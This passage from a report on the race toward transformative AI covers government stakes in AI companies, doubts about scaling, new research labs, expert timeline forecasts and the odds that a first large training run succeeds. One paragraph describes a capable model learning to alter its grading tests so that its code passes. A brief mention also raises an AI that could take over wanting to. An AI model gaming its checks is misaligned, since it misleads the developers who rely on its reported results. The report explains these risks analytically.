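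In September Trump announced an "AI Force" and said he would appoint a new official to oversee AI policy, but gave few details, according to Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’*. The accord the White House reached with six technology companies that month is voluntary.

Public ownership has also become a serious proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares. Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* says the government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Trump said in June that his team would look into a public stake. Sanders's plan could let the government direct a company without formally nationalising it. A 5 per cent stake would give it a share of the profits but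 little say over research.

None of the official measures merges developers or puts the government in charge of a training run. Even in *AI 2027*, the President rejects nationalisation because his advisers fear it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". After the theft he sends military and intelligence staff to help protect OpenBrain, but the company keeps building its models. A real president might go further after a theft or a serious attack. By then, merging several companies could take months that the government didn't think it had, and taking over or backing the leading company might be quicker.

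## The case for a newcomer, or for nobody soon

All the cases so far assume that some version of today's methods will lead to transformative AI. Many researchers doubt this. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in March 2025 in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Developers have changed their methods since then, notably by using far more reinforcement learning, so researchers might answer differently today.

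If the doubters are right, language models lack something that general intelligence needs, and adding more chips won't provide it. The rankings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then show who is best at a method that can't produce general intelligence, and would be little help in predicting who will be first. Some doubters have started companies to find what is missing. Others think nobody will find it for a decade or more.

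### Learning from few examples

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, about 150,000 times fewer. The comparison is a little unfair because the model can reproduce far more facts than any child, but the child still learns to speak and reason from very little language.

A lot of valuable work offers few examples to learn from. Programs and mathematical proofs exist in huge numbers, but a new branch of science, or a problem that only one company has, may offer only a handful of examples. A system that needs thousands of examples to learn each task could do very well at programming and mathematics but badly at work where examples are scarce.

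The best counter-evidence is that a model can learn quickly after its slow and expensive training. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 sample sentences in Kalamang, a New Guinean language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Sceptics can reply that Kalamang resembles other languages in many ways, so the problem wasn't entirely new to the model.

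Epoch AI's attempt to hand over its own work to AI models gives some support to both sides. The best models handled defined tasks well but struggled with experimental design, which is what we would expect if models learn quickly within familiar kinds of work and less well outside them.

### Learning on the job

Developers normally train a model, freeze its parameters and release it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains that the model therefore holds any document a user gives it in a temporary window and loses the text when the conversation ends. A new employee, by contrast, becomes more useful over months by absorbing corrections and learning how colleagues work.

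Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Further training changes parameters that a model also uses for other things, so new knowledge can damage old skills. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Continual learning would also make safety tests less reliable, because a model that passed them might behave differently a few months later.

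Today's developers get around the problem by having their agents write notes to files and read them back later, and by building models that can hold much more text in the temporary window. They also replace their models every few weeks or months, and each new model can learn from records of what the previous one did. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills, since reading a page of chess advice doesn't make anyone a strong player. Whether the problem matters for the race depends on how much of an AI researcher's skill a company can train into its next model.

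### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He wants AI to build an internal model of its surroundings and use it to predict what will happen next.

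He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that a machine can't learn from text alone what a small child learns by looking. But much of what the eye sends is repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, and people blind from birth develop normal intelligence with far less data.

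Learning from video is harder than learning from text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but a video has far too many possible next frames. LeCun's answer is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which ignores most of the detail. One part of the system, the encoder E, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it. Another part, the predictor P, uses the description of what the system has seen (x) to predict the description of what comes next (y). Training reduces the error:

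error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

If a car is approaching a red light, the system should learn to predict that the car will stop, but it needn't predict how every leaf beside the road will move. An encoder that gave every video the same description would make the prediction error zero without learning anything, so designers add a rule that forces the descriptions to differ.

The approach has had some success with robots. LeCun's group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. By Meta's account, the system could then control robot arms in new places, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. In May 2026 researchers close to LeCun published results that supported what JEPA aims to learn but showed that current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

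LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly the following year. Describing how objects behave is easier than handling them, so his doubts about robots could still be right. But an automated researcher would work mostly with code and data, so it might transform AI research without being able to handle physical objects.

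### The new companies

Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Not all of them reject today's methods; Thinking Machines, for example, sells a service for customising existing models.

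The table shows five developers that are looking for something different. Its sources also include Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) for Ineffable's funding and InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026) for World Labs.

| Company | Founder | Approach | Money | Results reported by early December 2026 |
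|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI | Secret | $7–8 billion raised | No public model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | Learning by trial and error, without human data | $1.1 billion raised | No product |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | World models, including JEPA | $1.03 billion raised | Still in research in September |
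| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI | Continual learning | – | – |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, of Stanford University | Models of three-dimensional space | Sold for $8.2 billion in shares, subject to approval | Marble, which generates explorable 3D scenes |

**SSI** has the most money and has revealed the least. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after getting rare access to SSI's research, and that its chips would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. The investment is a better sign than the usual rumours, but still a weak one, because Globes expects SSI to return the money by buying NVIDIA's processors.

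Globes reported a month later that SSI might have found a way for a model to update its parameters while reading. One of SSI's investors said the company would launch a language model within days, but it hadn't by early December. The most enthusiastic account came from a researcher who had tried a model from a company he didn't name. If the rumours are true, SSI, the richest newcomer, is trying to improve language models rather than replace them.

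**Ineffable Intelligence** makes a more complete break. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver told WIRED human data is like a fossil fuel that "provided an incredible shortcut", while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable source. He is following the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing only against itself. After each game, training made the moves that led to wins more likely, and the improved program then played itself again.

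A program learning chess has exact rules, unlimited practice games and a clear winner, but one learning to run a business or cure a disease has none of these. Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton propose that agents learn from long experience of the world and use world models to predict what their actions will do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. This could be hard, judging by DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, which first had to imitate 971,000 human games because trial and error alone didn't get it far enough in such a complicated game.

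AMI Labs has explained its theory publicly but has not published a timetable. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September that the company was still researching and building, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, which cited TechCrunch.

### Why an outsider might win, or fail to

A newcomer can pursue a new method without having to maintain an old one. OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep improving the models whose revenue pays for their chips, so a researcher there who wants to try something unproven competes for compute with work that will please customers next month. Tworek says the fundamental research he wants to do is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI.

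Sutskever has already taken part in one such upset. In 2012 he and two colleagues at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It misclassified 15.3 per cent of the images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and most of the field soon adopted neural networks. But the three researchers stayed independent only until 2013, when Google bought their company.

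The large developers can still respond by buying newcomers or hiring their leaders. AMD, a chip designer, agreed in 2026 to buy World Labs and take on its research team. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired SSI's chief executive. Some newcomers also depend on the companies they hope to beat. Ineffable, for example, gets its computing power from Google's cloud business (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

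A large developer can also copy a newcomer's method and run it on more chips. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model a little over four months after OpenAI's first, and a company with OpenAI's or Google's resources might need less time. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than SSI has raised since its founding. Sutskever says SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", so he doesn't expect a clever idea to make chips unimportant.

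If a newcomer's method needs only a tenth of the compute, but an established rival has twenty times as many chips, the rival would still have twice the effective compute with the old method, and twenty times as much once it had copied the new one. To win, an outsider therefore needs a method that does something the old one can't do at any affordable scale, and has to keep it secret long enough to use it. SSI's secrecy makes sense on this reasoning, but LeCun's and Silver's main ideas are already public, and Google DeepMind has built its own world models.

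### The view that nobody is close

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

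The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years after AI had transformed the rest of the economy. The forecast is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Once we allow for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI becomes more likely than not is later than 2050.

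Small changes in wording can move such forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

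Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, is less pessimistic. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said that AI agents still couldn't remember what people taught them and weren't reliable enough to replace an employee. He had learned at Tesla that much of the work remains after a good demonstration, because each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90 to 99 per cent, takes about as much work as getting to 90.

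The nines matter because errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent the figure is 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 98 per cent. The calculation assumes that the agent never notices its own mistakes, which is too pessimistic for programming, where it can run tests and try again. Karpathy said in the interview that coding agents had been of little use for his latest project, but within about three months he was writing most of his code with them.

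Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the problem is more basic than reliability. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but don't reliably learn the underlying rules. For example, a network trained only on short numbers may fail to add long ones, which anyone who understands addition can do. He wants to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

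Even if Marcus is right about the weakness, it may not leave the leaders stuck. Today's agents write programs and run them, so they can use exact rules when their own predictions would be unreliable. This looks much like the combination he recommends, and the established developers are the ones building it. His record is also a reason for some caution, since he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* a year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

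The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Experts who have underestimated progress on questions we can check deserve less trust on those we can't check yet, such as forecasts for 2050. They could still be right about AGI if it depends on abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

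Anthropic's share-sale filing also suggests that big changes could come much sooner. In a revised version, the company warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, as thezvi reports in *AI #193*. Companies have legal reasons to list anything that might happen, so the warning is not a forecast. If it comes true, Anthropic could use its models to search for whatever abilities they lack, with more chips than any newcomer has. A missing ability would then delay the leaders only if AI needed that ability to do the research.

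## What must be true for a first large training attempt to succeed

One argument is that if today's training methods need only more scale, the first developer to train at a large enough scale will get a transformative system at once. Rivals would have no partly successful attempts to learn from, so whoever started first would win.

In this section, a training attempt succeeds if it produces transformative AI, whether or not the result is safe. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a different test, which is whether people can safely depend on the first AI that could take over the world not wanting to. A training run could produce transformative AI and still fail that test.

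The argument depends on six premises:

- Small training runs predict how large ones will turn out.
- Lower loss brings the abilities that transformative AI needs.
- Settings that developers tune on small models also work on large ones.
- There is enough data to learn from and there are enough tasks to practise on.
- Many thousands of chips can work together for months.
- The developer needs no lessons that only an earlier large attempt could teach.

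Small doubts about each premise add up, as they do for the steps in *AI 2027*. If each of the six premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is only 53 per cent.

### Why the odds on each attempt matter

Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, take turns at a large training run, and that each run succeeds with probability p. Alder goes first. It wins immediately with probability p. It gets a second turn only if both companies fail, which has probability (1 − p)², and it is then back where it began. Its overall chance of winning, W, therefore satisfies:

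W = p + (1 − p)²W

Solving this gives W = 1/(2 − p). The table also shows what happens if Birch has more chips and can make two attempts for each of Alder's.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Alder's chance of winning if they alternate | Alder's chance if Birch makes two attempts per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 37% |

If attempts nearly always succeed, the company that goes first will almost always win, and Birch gains very little from its extra chips. If attempts usually fail, going first is only a slight advantage, and the company that can make more attempts is the favourite. A person's view of the six premises therefore affects which company they should expect to win, even if everyone agrees on who will start first.

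The calculation assumes that there are only two developers, that their chances are equal and never change, that neither gives up, and that one developer's result doesn't affect the other's. The last assumption is doubtful because Birch might learn from Alder's failures. If Birch's attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time and Alder's 10 per cent, Alder's chance of winning falls to 36 per cent despite its head start.

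But if both companies use the same method, Alder's failure also makes Birch less likely to succeed. Suppose the method is equally likely to be good, with a 90 per cent success rate, or poor, with a 10 per cent rate. Alder's first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, but Alder wins 72 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in the table, because the method is usually poor when Birch gets a turn.

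### Predicting the loss of a large model

The best support for the argument comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. The most widely used one is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and the exponent a determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the third term, which is the extra loss from having limited data.

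In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula to the results. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of data, this gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

A developer could train that model on a single H100 in two or three days, at the speeds assumed earlier for the one-gigawatt site. Now suppose it wants to know what would happen with 1,000 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this run takes a million times as much, or about six times what GPT-4 needed. The term for model size shrinks by a factor of 1,000^0.34, which is about 10.5, and the term for data by 1,000^0.28, or about 6.9:

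L = 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 1.80

Forecasts like this can work well in practice, and this premise has better evidence than any of the others. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Small errors in the fit can still matter. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula to data read off one of DeepMind's charts. Their version puts E at 1.82 and predicts a loss of 1.88 for the large model. That differs from the DeepMind version's prediction by 0.08, which is about two-thirds of the improvement the DeepMind version predicts from the final hundredfold increase in compute. The formula also assumes that the developer keeps the same kind of data and training method, and developers change both all the time.

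### From loss to abilities

A developer that could forecast a model's loss perfectly would still need to know what a model with that loss could do. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 essay in which Pachocki published the company's loss figures. He argues that loss on text a model has never seen is the most informative single measure of progress in AI. He reports this loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same quantity.

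The table follows Pachocki's account. Its second column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
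| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transform work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Unknown |

The improvement from 37 to 47 per cent seems small compared with the change in abilities. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer about to train such a model could have good reason to expect something new without knowing whether it would be an automated researcher.

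Averaging is one reason the loss is a poor measure of particular abilities. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of difficult reasoning. If a model learns that reasoning, its loss on those tokens might fall from 3 to 0.1, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.0003, too little to notice on a chart. The model could get the same drop by becoming slightly better at punctuation.

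Pachocki lists four limits of the measure, one of which is that developers are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code that the models hadn't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a word is one token and a model gives it a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. If the word is two tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the loss per token is about 0.69, though the prediction is no better.

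Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokens. This puts it close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But other developers lack Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's data.

Another limit is that predicting tokens isn't a task anyone cares about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A model could be very good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

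The loss also leaves out gains made after pretraining, which can be large. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company's models improved greatly in the almost three years between them. If abilities can rise that much while the loss barely changes, a developer needs to forecast more than the loss.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data, which is E in the scaling law. If it is 0.6, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the removable error. If it is 0.3, the same reduction removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach this minimum, but OpenAI can't say how close its models are.

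Thezvi also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divided text after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits it has little test data.

People who expect existing methods to produce transformative AI have to assume, often without saying so, either that models will keep getting more original or that they can help human researchers find something more original without being original themselves. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between two sceptical but divided researchers, describes asking a model about category theory, a branch of mathematics. The model answered well when many people had written about the question and poorly when the idea was new. OpenAI's recent results in mathematics support the assumption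 that models will keep getting more original, at least in a field where a computer can often check the answer.

### Settings, data and chips

Before a training run, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each adjustment moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes compute, while one that is too high may make the loss suddenly shoot up, and the model may never recover. Developers can try hundreds of settings on a small model, but doing so on the largest one would take too much compute.

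The best learning rate normally changes with a model's size. In a wider model, more parameters contribute to each result, so the same small change to each has a larger combined effect. In 2022 researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published a way to correct for this. In the simplest case, if a model is made 32 times as wide, the learning rate in its inner layers is divided by 32. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7 per cent as much compute as the training run.

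This is good evidence for the third premise, but it covers only some of the settings. Those that prevent a model from memorising its data don't transfer as reliably, because they depend on the amount of data and the length of training. A larger model can also become unstable in ways that a small one trained with ordinary settings never does. Google researchers later found that they could provoke some of these problems in small models by raising the learning rate, so a developer can look for them in advance.

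Data may become a tighter limit. DeepMind's results suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the one-gigawatt training run calculated earlier would need about 126 trillion tokens, and a run with ten times the compute would need about 400 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Developers can add private data, images and video, or have models write new text. Text written by models helps most where a program can check it, as with code and mathematics, and it is less clear how much it helps elsewhere.

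The chips in a large run must also work together reliably. They constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip can stop all the others. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would stop about every 15 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the run would lose two-fifths of its time.

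Developers reduce these losses by saving copies of the model frequently, keeping spare chips ready, and writing software that lets most of the chips continue when a few fail. These are difficult engineering problems, but they usually delay a run or raise its cost rather than prevent it. In a close race, however, a delay of a few months could let another developer make the first attempt.

### The cost of practice

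A developer that relies on reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as text. Work such as managing a business is hard to grade, and a model trained in a simulation learns only about the simulated business. If building transformative AI requires training on such work, the developer may have to create most of the tasks before the first large attempt can begin.

Researchers also know less about how reinforcement learning scales. According to Ericsson (2025), a blog post about the paper *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, different groups changed so many details at once that they often published conflicting findings. The paper was the first systematic attempt to fix this. It used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare methods, and found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Some methods had lower ceilings than others, and a method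 that looked better in a short run could end up worse in a long one.

Researchers used the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour training run to predict the second half, with good results. This is useful progress, but the forecast covered only a twofold increase in compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a 10,000-fold increase.

The most serious doubt about reinforcement learning is how much compute it needs. In November 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers had nearly exhausted the gains that required little compute. He started from two charts OpenAI had published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to think about its answers raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to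 66 per cent.

The second gain is about half the size of the first. On these charts, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, so reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20 to 80 per cent. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a similar gain, from about 26 to 88 per cent, for a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking, or three tenfold increases, to match the gain from one such step. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so it would take six, or a million times as much compute.

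This is partly because reinforcement learning provides little information. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and then get only a signal of whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

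At first, reinforcement learning brought large gains for little extra compute, as OpenAI apparently found with GPT-5. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Grok 4 appeared to have reached this point by July 2025, judging by xAI's figures. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would take a million data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity. He thought another tenfold or hundredfold increase might still bring a jump or two in reasoning ability.

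Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two replies. The first is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that is expensive today because it takes a lot of thinking may soon be cheap. The second is that there is very little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's slope comes mainly from one company's charts for one kind of mathematics test, and he accepts that he couldn't check it against other developers' training data. A better method could change the slope, especially if methods differ as much as they did in the paper Ericsson describes. Developers can also train a new model on the best answers an older one found by thinking for a long time, so some of the spending on thinking produces a lasting improvement.

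Another reply to Ord is that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Ord couldn't have known about the fall when he wrote that progress from scaling up pretraining had stalled, leaving longer thinking as the main way to use more compute. He may well be right that nobody can reach transformative AI just by adding more of the reinforcement learning used for o1, but developers have found other ways to improve their models.

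### What only a large attempt can teach

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example, and explains that engineers manage this by first working on similar problems where less is at stake. Two Apollo crews flew around the Moon before anyone landed on it, and one of them tested the lander in lunar orbit. Small training runs serve the same purpose for AI developers, as long as large models fail in the same ways as small ones.

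Some failures may appear only in a capable model. For example, a developer might reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. A weak model can earn the reward only by writing better programs, but a stronger one might discover how to alter the tests, and training would then make it better at cheating. Earlier runs with small models would not have revealed the fault, because those models weren't capable enough to exploit it. The developer would have to fix the grading and repeat much of the training.

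Outsiders can't tell how likely such surprises are, and people inside the companies may not know either. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on training compute in online forums, thinks nobody, including the leading companies, can yet know whether the next increases in scale will produce agents reliable enough to automate AI research. If he is right, a company can be confident that its next model will be better without knowing whether it will be able to automate AI research.

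### Moderate steps and sudden ones

Developers of language models rarely have to risk everything on a single large increase in computing power. The hundredfold increases between early GPT models soon became impractical. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, repeating them every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. Epoch AI's Josh You called that unrealistic, though he thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year. Developers have since moved to smaller, more frequent increases.

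This changes what p means. The next language model is very likely to be better than the last, but unlikely to be the first to reach transformative AI. The bottom row of the table is the better guide to a race between two such developers. Starting a particular run a month early helps very little, and each company can learn from its own earlier models and often from its rival's.

Pachocki describes how the steps might suddenly become larger. When OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing mathematical problems one after another. He thinks AI could conceivably make a similar series of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. A company that combined several of them in one run might skip a level that its rivals had expected to take a year. It would still test each discovery on small models first, so it would have a reasonable idea of the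 loss before starting the run.

The argument that the first attempt will succeed fits a new kind of training better than it fits language models. One reason to think a much more efficient kind is possible comes from comparing AI with a human lifetime. A common estimate puts the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

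By this estimate, GPT-4 used about 20 lifetimes' worth of compute, and the one-gigawatt run would use nearly 5,000. One lifetime's worth takes about 460,000 hours on an H100 at the speeds assumed earlier, which would cost less than $1 million at $2 an hour. Reasonable estimates of the brain's computing power range from a hundredth of the one used here to a hundred times as much, so the cost could be from about $9,000 to $90 million.

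If chips could learn as efficiently as a brain does, most companies and universities could afford at least one attempt. But this comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child is born with. The comparison shows that some learning method can produce general intelligence with this much compute, given the right starting point, but it doesn't show how to find that method.

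Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, thinks the brain's starting point must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the human genome. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects someone to discover a brain-like method that has little in common with language models. He guesses it could be trained and run at human level on something like one gaming graphics card. He doesn't think language models will ever reach that level, so he rejects the claim that the existing method suffices. He still makes the best case that a first serious attempt could succeed.

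He argues that language models gain impressive abilities early because they imitate what people have written, but that this also makes it hard for them to go far beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, its makers would have solved nearly all the hard problems and could then improve it quickly by making it larger and faster.

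Byrnes thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He puts the whole change at two years at most, and doesn't rule out a single training run passing both milestones within a week.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely improve this abruptly, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, which could have appeared many years earlier. His estimate of the compute also rests largely on his own opinions about how the brain works, and neuroscientists still disagree about what the cortex does. A new method might well learn badly at first, and its makers would then go through a series of disappointing attempts after all. Byrnes gives a wide range for AGI's arrival, probably in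 5 to 25 years.

If he is right, p could be close to 1, and the first developer to try would almost certainly win. But we still couldn't predict which developer that would be. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew the method, and the companies with the largest data centres would have no particular advantage in finding it.

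## How large training runs have turned out

Developers have described some of their large training runs in enough detail for us to check the argument against what happened. These runs show how often developers got the model they wanted, what went wrong, and how much time they lost to failures. We can't use them to estimate p, because none was an attempt to reach transformative AI in a single step.

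The table lists twelve runs, dated by release or by the first public account. "Reported" marks claims by journalists or outside analysts that the developer hasn't confirmed. A dash means there is no known technical failure.

| Run | Date | What was new | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion parameters, 6,144 chips | Beat earlier models on many tests | About 20 sudden jumps in the loss |
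| Meta, OPT-175B | May 2022 | Open copy of GPT-3, with a public logbook | Roughly matched GPT-3 | Hardware faults, unstable training |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | March 2023 | Final loss forecast from small models | Led the ECI for 352 days | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 16,384 chips | Close to the best closed models | 419 unexpected interruptions |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Ten times GPT-4's effective compute | Better than GPT-4o, but expensive and soon withdrawn | A software bug; reasoning models overtook it |
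| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview) | Nearly 2 trillion parameters | Never released | Weak results (reported) |
| DeepSeek, successor to R1 | August 2025 | Huawei chips | No successful run on them (reported) | Unstable chips and poor software (reported) |
| OpenAI, unnamed attempts | November 2025 | Unknown | At least one may have failed (reported) | Bugs in pretraining (reported) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Larger than the Opus models (reported) | Large gains, notably in coding | – |
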